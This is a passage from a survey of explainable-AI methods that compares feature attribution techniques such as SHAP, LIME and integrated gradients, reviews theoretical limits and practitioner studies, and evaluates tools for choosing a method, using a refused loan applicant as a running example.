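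Sundararajan and colleagues give a very similar example, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two inputs. The researchers call preferring one result "somewhat subjective", though it seems less so once someone has said what they want the scores for.

The axis fails for one of these rules and holds for the other, and a bank with a large network can't tell from the label which case applies. Some theory covers when methods agree across the axis. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes the Shapley value as an average over many paths from baseline to input, each switching one feature at a time, so it agrees with integrated gradients whenever the single straight path gives the same scores as that average. *Feature Attribution from First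 Principles* (2025) proves that on a smooth enough model, any method that satisfies completeness and two other common axioms gives gradient times input plus a remainder. The threshold rule has a kink between the baseline and the applicant, and for that rule the remainder is as large as the scores.

Theory also helps compare integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which surveys had labelled in opposite ways. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that one version of DeepLIFT matches integrated gradients for small changes to the input, if the network has only linear layers and simple one-way nonlinearities. Attention layers and skip connections break the equivalence, so whether the two methods belong together depends partly on the network.

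### The choices behind the scores

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) complain that the usual categories, including "gradient-based" and "perturbation-based", are "loose collections of approaches that seldom share a precise mechanism". They show that 26 existing methods all simulate removing features from a model, and that three choices define each method: how it removes features, which model behaviour it analyses, and how it summarises each feature's influence.

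The bank can remove income from an application in several ways. It can enter zero, which describes someone with no income. It can draw an income at random from its other customers, which might give a student a surgeon's salary. Or it can make a conditional draw, using only customers who resemble the applicant in other respects. Random and conditional draws give the same result only if the features are independent, and the features on a loan form are not. Covert and colleagues favour conditional draws because they are the only option consistent with the standard axioms of probability. But Janzing and colleagues showed that SHAP with conditional draws can give a large score to a feature the model ignores.

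The behaviour can be a single prediction, the error of that prediction, or the error over a whole dataset. The local/global axis describes this choice. SHAP, a local method, explains one prediction, while SAGE, a global method, explains the error over a dataset. Both can remove features conditionally and both summarise with Shapley values, so two methods on opposite sides of the most common axis can differ in only one of the three choices. Occlusion and SHAP are both local and perturbation-based, yet they differ in how they remove features and how they summarise. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by mixing the choices.

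Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, cover fewer methods but include gradient-based ones. They prove that eight popular methods all do the same thing, which is to fit a simple model $g$ to the complex model $f$ near the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\;\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the neighbourhood it comes from, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the two models. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features off in random combinations and differ only in how they weight the combinations. Integrated gradients shrinks the whole input by a random factor and matches gradients instead of outputs. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input and averages the gradients over the noisy copies.

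From this they derive a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the lowest worst-case error that any model of the same simple kind could achieve over all inputs. If the network isn't linear, every linear explanation of it is poor somewhere. The proof builds the bad neighbourhood around a point chosen to make the explanation fail, so users may not care about that neighbourhood. Still, the theorem means that nobody can name the best method without first specifying a neighbourhood.

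Han and colleagues suggest choosing methods whose explanations, at a minimum, recover the model when it is itself linear. If a linear credit score rises by 0.01 for every £1,000 of income, then for an applicant earning £30,000, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME (a version of LIME that uses continuous noise) all return the weight, 0.01. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input return the weight multiplied by the input, which is 0.30. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three methods for continuous data. They recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion for yes-or-no data, and none of the eight for features with several discrete values, such as a count of late payments.

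This concrete advice depends on the type of data rather than on any of the three shared axes. But 0.30 is correct as a measure of how much income contributed to the score, whereas 0.01 is how much another £1,000 would add. The requirement determines which question to ask as much as which method to use.

Han and colleagues also found that some gradient methods agreed more with perturbation methods than with other gradient methods. On networks trained on life expectancy data from the World Health Organization, the explanations formed two clusters. SmoothGrad and plain gradients were in one, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input were in the other. They then tested how well each method identified unimportant features. Setting those features to zero favored the larger cluster, while adding random noise to them favored SmoothGrad and plain gradients. The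 choice of perturbation therefore largely determines which methods do best in such a test.

### What complete and linear methods cannot tell a user

When methods share an exact property, one proof can cover all of them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves results about methods that are both complete and *linear*. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, even though SHAP is perturbation-based and integrated gradients is gradient-based.

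They consider a user who wants to know what happens if one feature moves a short distance from its present value. An applicant might ask whether more income would help, and a hospital might ask whether its X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark. The user looks at the attribution and decides between two possible behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the probability of a correct decision when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Both are worst cases over all the models that the user considers possible. A coin flip scores 0.5 on each. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no decision rule based on a complete and linear attribution beats guessing:

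$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The theorem needs two assumptions. At least part of the baseline must lie outside the small region around the input that the user asks about. The set of possible models must also include ones that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Standard neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply, and most attribution methods give the right answer.

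A one-feature example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network scores 0.20 for an income of zero, which is the baseline, and 0.42 for this applicant's £30,000. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, +0.22, whatever the network does in between. At £30,000, one network's score might still be rising steadily, while another's might have peaked at £25,000 and be falling. The applicant sees +0.22 from both and can't tell whether a pay rise would help. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours and any attribution value.

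Plain gradients don't have this problem when the change to a feature is small enough. A test based on the gradient then always detects whether the output reacts to the feature. Complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing, because they depend on how the model behaves at a baseline that may be far away.

A worst case over all possible models could be too pessimistic about the ones people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied specific models. For a family of simple one-feature polynomials, they prove that complete and linear methods get the sign of the slope wrong between a quarter and a half of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and compared the attributions with what happened when they changed each feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment.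 Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The theorem shows that meeting its two requirements, as SHAP and integrated gradients do, doesn't help a method answer this kind of question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* overstates this result by summarising it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a different complaint, that it is hardly surprising if a linear explanation fails on a complex model. It proves that attribution also fails on very simple functions when features are correlated, and that scores for groups of features can avoid the problem.

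The theorem leaves open the most direct approach, which is to run the model again. If the applicant asks whether another £5,000 would help, the bank can change the income and look at the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for detecting whether a model reacts to one feature, $n$ such runs at random points give perfect specificity and a sensitivity of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

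where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest reaction that matters, $\delta$ is how far the feature moves and $L$ is a limit on how fast the output can change. With $L = 1$, a reaction of 1% and a move of 5%, five runs already give 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, though, and ten features together need about 20,000 runs to pass 90%. The bank also has to state its question precisely before it can use this approach at all.

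The category "complete and linear" therefore predicts behavior that matters to a refused applicant, but surveys don't usually classify methods this way.

### A taxonomy designed to give results

After auditing ten other taxonomies, Søgaard proposed one for proving things about whole classes of methods. It has two axes. A method is *global* if it fits parameters to a sample of data, and *local* otherwise. It is *backward* if it sends gradients or similar scores back through the network, and *forward* otherwise. Integrated gradients is local and backward, and a probe is global and forward.

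Søgaard derives six observations from these definitions. One that would be useful to the bank is that global methods can at best be approximately faithful, and only on data like the data they were fitted to. If the bank uses a global method, such as a small tree fitted to its network's decisions on last year's applicants, it should measure how often the method and the network disagree, and measure again when the mix of applicants changes.

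Søgaard argues that no two methods from different classes can be equivalent, because they consist of different kinds of steps. This is true of the procedures, but the explanations users see can still converge. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that this happens with SmoothGrad and C-LIME as the number of samples grows. SmoothGrad is a backward method because it averages gradients, while C-LIME is a forward method because it fits a linear model to the network's outputs.

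Søgaard also holds that only forward methods can analyse individual layers for a single input, because local backward methods output scores only for the input. Grad-CAM fits this claim awkwardly, because it sends gradients back only as far as a network's last convolutional layer and scores positions there. Its variant LayerCAM combines such maps from several layers.

On Søgaard's definition, a method is unfaithful if the parameters it fits don't match the model exactly. Local methods cannot be unfaithful in this sense because they fit no parameters and only read off quantities, although people may misinterpret the result.

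Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had already published results that are hard to reconcile with this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. The researchers replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each method's maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels, then compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. In both tests, the maps should differ greatly if the method explains what a network has learned.

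Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. It works like the plain gradient, except that it discards negative values as it passes them back through the network. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes in a picture without using a model.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how one compared the maps. The signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the bird in the picture was still visible in the maps, because both methods multiply gradients by the input.

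Guided backpropagation and plain gradients are both local, backward, post-hoc, model-specific and gradient-based, so a developer couldn't have used any of these labels to predict the problem with guided backpropagation. Søgaard could reply that its maps are correct readings of the quantity it computes, and that developers are wrong to treat that quantity as an explanation. This reply saves the claim but makes it useless for choosing a method. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) mentions an "explanation" that returns the largest number in the input, whatever the model. This method fits no parameters, so on Søgaard's definition it couldn't be unfaithful either.

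LIME fits weights, which should make it global, but Søgaard lists it as local. That classification implies that LIME can't be unfaithful, yet its inventors warn that it may be unfaithful to a very non-linear model.

The sanity checks can only rule methods out. A method that passes responds to the model but isn't necessarily useful, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cautions that the results apply to a particular implementation and dataset, not to a formula. Its comparison of 13 methods hints at a better predictor than category: *implementation invariance*, the property that two networks with the same output for every input get the same explanation. The only two methods it lists as failing are also the only two that clearly lack this property.

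### When the model matters more than the method

Recent theory suggests that the model may be a better guide than the method. Günther and colleagues consider a user who knows what class of model the bank uses, such as decision trees, and has seen one prediction. An explanation is informative if it rules out some of the ways the model could still behave on other inputs. An explanation can meet this low bar and still be of little practical use.

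Many popular methods fail this test if the model can be arbitrarily complex. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but become informative if the slope can't change too quickly. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about trees of limited depth, because its scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can do anything on other inputs without affecting the scores, as long as its average output stays the same. Counterfactuals are also uninformative about complex models, unless the method guarantees the nearest one, which tells the applicant that no smaller change would have reversed the decision. Practical search algorithms don't offer this guarantee.

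Methods from very different categories therefore fail on complex models and succeed on simple ones. An applicant can learn something from SHAP if the bank uses a decision tree of depth at most four, but none of these methods comes with a guarantee if the bank rents a network it knows nothing about. Günther and colleagues suggest publishing information about a model's robustness alongside its explanations, which would help users more than labeling the method more precisely.

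The data can impose limits too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated and equally good models rank them differently. If income and credit limit rise and fall together, retraining the network may swap their ranks. How uneven the scores are depends on the kind of model. The paper derives an attribution ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ for gradient-boosted trees, or about 5 when the correlation $\rho$ is 0.9, and an infinite ratio for the lasso, a linear model that drops redundant features. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) studies explanations that identify a part of the input sufficient to determine the label. For some tasks no such explanation exists, because an example with one label can be contained entirely in an example with another.

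Even methods in a category as narrow as "counterfactual explanation" can have incompatible guarantees. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves that a method that satisfies the axioms Success, Non-Triviality and Feasibility cannot satisfy any of the paper's other six axioms.

Two results from 2026 apply to whole categories, and both concern what a method has access to. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP, which learn about a model by masking features, as receivers on a noisy communication channel. If an explanation needs more detail than the masked queries can carry, no such method can recover it reliably, even when a simple and correct explanation exists.

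*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that a method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can never certify procedural fairness, which concerns how the model reaches its decisions as well as what it decides. Two networks could agree on every applicant's score even though only one of them infers the applicant's ethnicity along the way. This limit should matter to regulators, and it appears to follow from the model-agnostic label alone.

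The paper extends the limit to post-hoc methods in general, which goes too far, since a probe is post-hoc and might well detect ethnicity in the network's activations. But the limit does cover some model-specific methods. Two networks with identical outputs everywhere also have identical slopes, so integrated gradients would give both the same scores. A regulator who ruled out model-agnostic methods because of this limit and chose integrated gradients instead would be no better off.

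## How do practitioners choose a method?

People who use explanation methods mostly seem to pick ones that are popular and easy to implement. *Position* surveyed 34 people with direct experience of these methods and asked why they had chosen the one they used in a recent project. Respondents could give more than one reason. Just over half (52.9%) said the method was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% said it was popular, and 29.4% said rigorous research backed it.

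Feature attribution was the most common class of method, with 24 mentions across 16 different techniques. Some of this variety may reflect different tasks, but 23.5% of respondents said they hadn't known which method to choose. In addition, 44.1% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, which leaves them little basis for choosing a method except its documentation and reputation.

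These reasons are understandable. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who explain language-processing models, most of them in industry. Some complained that poorly maintained libraries made certain methods hard to use. A well-maintained library saves work, but that doesn't mean the method answers the user's question.

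The survey in *Position* had only 34 respondents, and 70.6% of them were academics. The team ran it to find out whether the most useful applications were hidden inside companies, according to Srinivas (2026) in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a blog post about the paper. Only six respondents worked in industry, which is too few to answer that question.

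The survey question was also about why people chose a specific method "within the chosen class", so they would already have picked a class, such as counterfactual explanations. The four reasons in the results don't include fit with a goal. Some respondents may have settled on counterfactuals because they wanted to give applicants a target, and only then looked for the best-documented library. If so, a taxonomy could have helped them choose the class, which the survey didn't cover.

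Most respondents said the method had helped with their goals, 44.1% significantly and 32.4% moderately. Only one person said it hadn't helped at all. But 23.5% hadn't checked whether the explanations were correct, including some who assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. The researchers acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond.

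### More methods, few user studies

The research literature mostly gives practitioners more methods to choose from. *Position* analysed 617 conference papers and found that 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% formally defined what explainability was supposed to achieve, and 11% included a user study, while 56% tested faithfulness. Practitioners who read these papers can often learn how closely a method follows a model, but rarely whether the explanations helped anyone.

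A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, coded the papers by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed. The researchers checked only 25 of the roughly 12,000 answers by hand, chosen at random, and agreed with 22 (88%). An error rate of 12% would hardly change the conclusion that most papers propose new methods, but it could greatly affect the two figures of 11%. If the model wrongly answered "yes" one time in ten, it would report user studies in about 10% of papers even if there were none.

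The share of papers with user studies was between 9% and 11% at all six conferences, although a consistent error would also produce similar shares. It was about 19% at two other conferences, on computer vision and language processing. The analysis left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

### When two explanations disagree

Many practitioners run several methods on the same prediction and then have to decide which one to believe. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements between methods.

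The data scientists interviewed counted two explanations as disagreeing if they differed in which features came top, or in the order or sign of those features. All but one said that the scores themselves weren't comparable between methods. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against the same denial in another. By the interviewees' standard, occlusion and the Shapley value agree about the bank's threshold rule, even though occlusion gives each feature twice as much credit as the Shapley value does.

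Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k}$$

Here $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of the $k$ features with the largest scores in explanations $A$ and $B$, ignoring their signs. Suppose the bank runs both SHAP and LIME on the refused application and gets these scores:

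| Feature | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Late payments | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Card debt | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| Steady job | +0.04 | +0.05 |

With $k = 3$, SHAP's top features are income, late payments and card debt, while LIME's are income, card debt and steady job. They share two of the three, so feature agreement is 2/3. *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Only income does, so the result is 1/3. *Sign agreement* is also 1/3, because card debt lowers the score in one explanation and raises it in the other. *Signed rank agreement*, which requires both the position and the sign to match, is again 1/3.

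The remaining two measures compare the order of any features the user selects. If the bank selects all four, SHAP and LIME order four of the six pairs the same way, so their *pairwise rank agreement* is 0.67. Their *rank correlation*, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is 0.4. Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.5 or any of the other measures is below 0.75. The SHAP and LIME explanations therefore disagree non-trivially on all six measures.

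The researchers then measured disagreement between LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. They used models trained on records of criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset), German loan applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that features ranked near the top by one method tended to be ranked near the bottom by the other. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to that for logistic regression, or stronger.

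On the defendants' records, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients. But the methods in one pair disagreed with those in the other, although all four are gradient-based. This is the same split that Han and colleagues found in the life expectancy data. On news articles, the category was a better guide, because gradient-based methods agreed with each other more than with LIME or Kernel SHAP. Agreement was low overall, however. For the top 11 words, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. (Two random orderings of a typical sentence in the dataset would score about 0.02.)

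For photographs, agreement between methods depended heavily on what counted as a feature. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with each other. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, was 0.001.

When two methods explain the same prediction differently, neither explanation is necessarily wrong, since they may be answers to different questions. People who run both methods still have to choose between them.

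Krishna and colleagues selected five pairs of strongly disagreeing explanations for the COMPAS network's predictions. They asked 25 people which explanation in each pair they would rely on, with "it depends" as a third option. About half of the participants were academics, and 12 had taken part in the earlier interviews. When participants saw a disagreement, they picked Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input only 7.0% of the time.

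About a third of the participants' reasons (33%) concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Almost as many (32%) were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition. Choosing this way is risky for a developer looking for faults in a model. For example, LIME's list of words for the newsgroup classifier, which included "Posting", looked implausible, and a developer who trusted only plausible explanations would have missed the real fault it exposed.

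Another 23% of the reasons were that LIME and SHAP are better for data in tables. This is the closest anyone in the study came to choosing by category. The rule is doubtful because Han and colleagues' advice varies with the type of feature, and one table can contain several types. COMPAS, for example, includes the defendant's sex, length of stay in jail and number of prior crimes.

The researchers also asked about everyday work. Of the 19 participants who had used explanation methods and answered the question, 14 said they encountered disagreements. Seven of these 14 used personal rules of thumb, such as ease of implementation or a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. The other two proposed measuring something like fidelity. Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups as 86% of participants in the study, but the 86% is 12 of the 14 who encountered disagreements.

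The study shows that people lack a shared procedure for choosing a method, but it doesn't show that they chose badly. Participants learned what the network predicted but had no task to use the explanation for, so "it depends" may have been the best answer.

Han and colleagues followed up this study by examining why the methods differ. Krishna and colleagues cite that work and suggest defining the goal of an explanation first, then choosing the method that best meets it. There is little sign that practitioners have changed how they choose. The rules of thumb in this study included ease of implementation and good documentation, which were also among the most common reasons in the 2026 survey.

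### Trust in popular tools

Popularity can also make people less critical of a tool once they have chosen it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, asked 11 data scientists at a large technology company to explore a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

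Each participant had either SHAP or a package for generalized additive models (GAMs). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a person can plot and read every part. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another trusted SHAP's values partly because the tool was popular, but admitted to not fully understanding what the values were.

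In a follow-up survey of 197 people, the researchers gave some participants charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready for deployment.

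People with the GAM charts answered more questions correctly than people with SHAP, and found the task less demanding. The two packages draw different charts and were explaining different models, so the study can't show that people did better because GAMs are ante-hoc and SHAP is post-hoc. Kaur and colleagues stress that they compared two particular tools.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) later reported an experiment with 119 practitioners, some of whom had no explanation tool. Those given charts from SHAP or a GAM spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without a tool, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools didn't fix the problem, and people found them harder to use. The researchers think participants were *satisficing*, or settling for an answer that seemed good enough.

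Both tools did worse than no tool here, although one was ante-hoc and the other post-hoc. Before choosing between categories of explanation, the bank's developers should ask whether examining the data and the model directly would work better.

### Ruling methods out

Taxonomies help people rule out methods that can't run or can't give the required kind of explanation, which leaves fewer methods to compare. Researchers rule out methods for these reasons in their own experiments. Krishna and colleagues couldn't apply the gradient-based methods to their tree-based models, which have no gradients. Kaur and colleagues wanted both local and global explanations for their 2020 study, and preferred SHAP and GAMs to LIME partly because LIME provides only local ones.

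Running time is harder to infer from a taxonomy, since the label "model-agnostic" doesn't indicate how long a method will take. Kaur and colleagues wanted to use SHAP to explain the same GAM that the other participants saw, but the computation wasn't feasible with the SHAP package, so they had to use a different model.

Companies have run into the same problem. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed more than thirty people at about twenty organisations. Technical limits made it hard to provide explanations in real time, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that estimating the influence of individual training examples took too much computation to deploy at scale. People interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues complained of slow explanations and high memory use, and said their usual methods became infeasible for large language models. They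 also wanted tools that could explain generated text, because existing ones covered only a fixed set of classification tasks.

For the bank, the constraints might look like this:

| Constraint | What it rules out | Do the three shared axes show this? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank sees only a vendor's scores | Integrated gradients and TCAV | Yes, model-agnostic or model-specific |
| The bank has to keep its current network | Replacing the network with a small decision tree | Yes, ante-hoc or post-hoc |
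| The regulator wants an overview of the model | LIME on its own | Yes, local or global |
| The model is a random forest | Gradient-based methods | Partly, because "model-specific" doesn't say which models |
| Applicants need an explanation within seconds | Methods that run a slow model thousands of times | No |
| The bank wants to explain a letter written by a language model | Tools that only handle classification | No |

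A bank could look up the answers in the first three rows before running anything. To fill in the fifth row, it would have to time the methods on its own computers, since a method that is fast on a small model may be far too slow on a large one.

### Choosing among the rest

Once the bank has ruled out what it can't use, it may still have LIME, Kernel SHAP and counterfactual explanations to choose from. It would probably choose LIME or Kernel SHAP. All 15 people interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues had used SHAP, LIME or both, usually for classification. Six had used gradient-based methods. Some added other methods to compare the explanations or get a different kind.

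Eleven of the 15 said that the methods they used weren't sufficient for their goals. Most people in the 2026 survey found their methods helpful, but the questions were different, and a method can help a developer find one bug and still fall short of what a client needs. Both samples are small, and neither study measured how well people performed with the explanations.

Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations often hadn't defined what their explanations were for, which left them without a clear goal for choosing a method. Most deployments served machine learning engineers debugging the model rather than the people affected by its decisions. Feature importance scores were the most common technique, and Shapley values were the most common kind. An engineer may be able to work with such scores, but if a bank adopts SHAP because its engineers already use it, a refused applicant gets a list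 of scores when she may have wanted to know how to qualify.

Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, set out this mismatch formally. They describe a user's uncertainty, $\omega$, by the model's input, its output and the gap in the user's understanding, including why the user wants to fill it. Only some of the available techniques, $E^*(\omega)$, can resolve that uncertainty. A *selection problem* occurs when the chosen technique, $\hat{e}$, isn't one of them:

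$$\hat{e} \notin E^*(\omega)$$

Two applicants refused by a bank could both ask "Why was I refused?" for different reasons. One wants to apply again, and a counterfactual would help her. The other suspects that the bank treats her neighbourhood unfairly, and needs to know how the model behaves across many applicants. Vlases and Morrison argue that users often don't know what each technique can do, while developers who know the techniques may not know what the user wants. Most interfaces still require either the user or the developer to pick a technique before anyone sees an explanation.

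The argument is plausible, but its central premise, that people can't reliably match questions to techniques, needs testing. Vlases and Morrison support it partly by pointing out that researchers had to create a bank of typical user questions, and that people who applied it found some of its questions hard to tell apart. They leave to future studies how often people choose the wrong technique, and whether end users or developers have more trouble.

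Such a study would also need to find out whether a taxonomy helps people choose a method. Krishna et al. gave participants summaries of six methods and links to the original papers, but didn't compare people who had a taxonomy with people who didn't. The survey in *Position* recorded which classes of method people used, but didn't ask how they chose the class. Bhatt et al. and Dhaini et al. report which methods people used and what problems they had, but not whether anyone consulted a taxonomy first.

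## Can decision trees and question lists turn a taxonomy into a choice?

Several researchers have built or proposed tools that use a taxonomy to help people choose a method. The user supplies information about the explanation they need and gets back a short list of methods. The tools differ mainly in the information they require: answers to technical questions, a set of required properties, a question in plain English, or somebody's role. Such help is still fairly rare. *XAIR* (2023), a review of 227 articles organised by the steps of building software, mentions only a few earlier reviews that try to help practitioners deal with the many competing taxonomies.

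### A decision tree

Arya and colleagues drew their taxonomy as a decision tree and placed the eight methods in their toolkit, AI Explainability 360, at the ends of its branches. The first question is whether the explanation should be static or interactive. An interactive explanation lets people ask for more detail, or for another kind of explanation, until they are satisfied. The second question is whether it should cover the data or the model. Anyone who picks the model then chooses between local and global explanations. Local explanations come from either a model that produces its own explanations or a post-hoc method, which can use features or similar cases. Global explanations come from either a directly interpretable model or a post-hoc method, which can be a surrogate or a visualisation.

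One worked example is a refused loan applicant who wants to know why the bank turned him down and what he could change. His path through the tree is static, model, local, post-hoc, features, and it ends at the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM). CEM finds a minimal set of feature values sufficient to keep the refusal, and a minimal change that would reverse it. That change is close to a counterfactual explanation and seems to be what he wants.

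But the path ends at CEM only because the toolkit has no other method on that branch. When Arya and colleagues classify the wider literature, they put LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations there too. So an applicant not limited to the toolkit ends up with CEM plus the three methods the bank couldn't choose between at the start.

A bank that rents its network might not be able to run CEM anyway. The toolkit's code groups CEM with "white-box" explainers, which generally need access to a model's internals. The tree has no question about access, so it leaves out the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods, one of the most useful for ruling methods out.

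Arya and colleagues don't follow a developer through the tree, but they say a developer might want to know where the network is more or less confident. The bank's developer would find no branch for this. If the developer settles for an overview of the network, the branches static, model, global, post-hoc and surrogate lead to ProfWeight, which uses the network to reweight the training examples and then retrains a simple model on them. The toolkit has no visualisation method to use instead. If the developer is free to replace the network, the directly interpretable branch leads to BRCG, which learns a short yes-or-no rule, and GLRM, which learns a weighted sum of rules.

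The questions use the field's own vocabulary, so the toolkit's website has a glossary, and Arya and colleagues expect that a data scientist will usually answer for the applicant. The data scientist still has to work out that "What could I change?" means "post-hoc" and "features".

### A searchable list of properties

Speith proposes a database in which people could search and sort methods by any property they care about. A psychologist might start with the output format, and a developer with the access a method needs. Speith sees Sokol and Flach's fact sheets as a step in this direction. The sheets describe each method on more than 30 dimensions, so that people can compare methods point by point.

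For the refused applicant, the bank would filter for local, post-hoc, model-agnostic methods and again get LIME, Kernel SHAP and counterfactual explanations. Filtering further by the kind of result wouldn't separate counterfactual explanations from LIME in Speith's own taxonomy, which puts both under feature relevance even though one gives a target income and the other a list of scores.

Speith also considers sorting methods by fidelity, and expects model-specific methods to be more faithful. But it would be hard to give each method a single fidelity value, because fidelity varies from case to case.

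Speith's other proposal is a decision tree that would lead people to methods in the database. An early question could be whether the system already exists or still has to be designed. The same question could come up at several points, so that one method could serve several purposes. Speith reads Arya and colleagues' tree, by contrast, as never repeating a question. High-stakes uses might need a separate tree that excludes some methods, and people outside computer science might need another. Speith describes these trees but doesn't draw one, so applicants and developers don't yet have one to follow.

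### Questions that users ask

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, start from what a person would ask about an AI system. Their XAI Question Bank sorts about 50 typical questions into nine main categories. A designer finds the category that a user's question belongs to and looks up which kinds of method can answer it. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, later developed the lookup table into a guide with named methods. Here are seven of the nine categories, with questions from the loan example:

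| Category | Question | What the 2021 guide lists |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did the bank refuse me? | LIME, SHAP, LOCO, Anchors, ProtoDash |
| Why not | Why didn't the bank accept me? | CEM, prototype counterfactuals, ProtoDash |
| How to be that | What would get me accepted? | CEM, counterfactuals, DiCE |
| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the decision? | CEM, Anchors |
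| What if | What if I earned £5,000 more? | Partial dependence plots, ALE, What-if Tool |
| How | How does the network score people in general? | Seven methods, including ProfWeight, BRCG and a surrogate decision tree |
| Performance | How reliable is the network? | Accuracy figures, uncertainty estimates, documentation |

LOCO leaves out one feature at a time, Anchors finds a rule that is enough to determine the prediction, ProtoDash finds similar cases, and DiCE produces several different counterfactuals. The table omits the categories on the training data and the system's output, which both lead to documentation.

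The methods the guide offers depend heavily on how the applicant words her question. If she asks "Why did the bank refuse me?", it offers five methods, including LIME and SHAP. If she asks "What would get me accepted?", it offers three, all of which look for changes that would reverse the decision. The original 2020 table, which lists nine kinds of method rather than individual methods, has the same pattern. Seven of the nine can answer a "Why" question in at least some cases, but only three can answer "How to be that".

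A person Liao and colleagues interviewed in 2020 had run into this problem with LIME. LIME could attribute a poor sales forecast for a pair of trousers to the boot cut, but that didn't show whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

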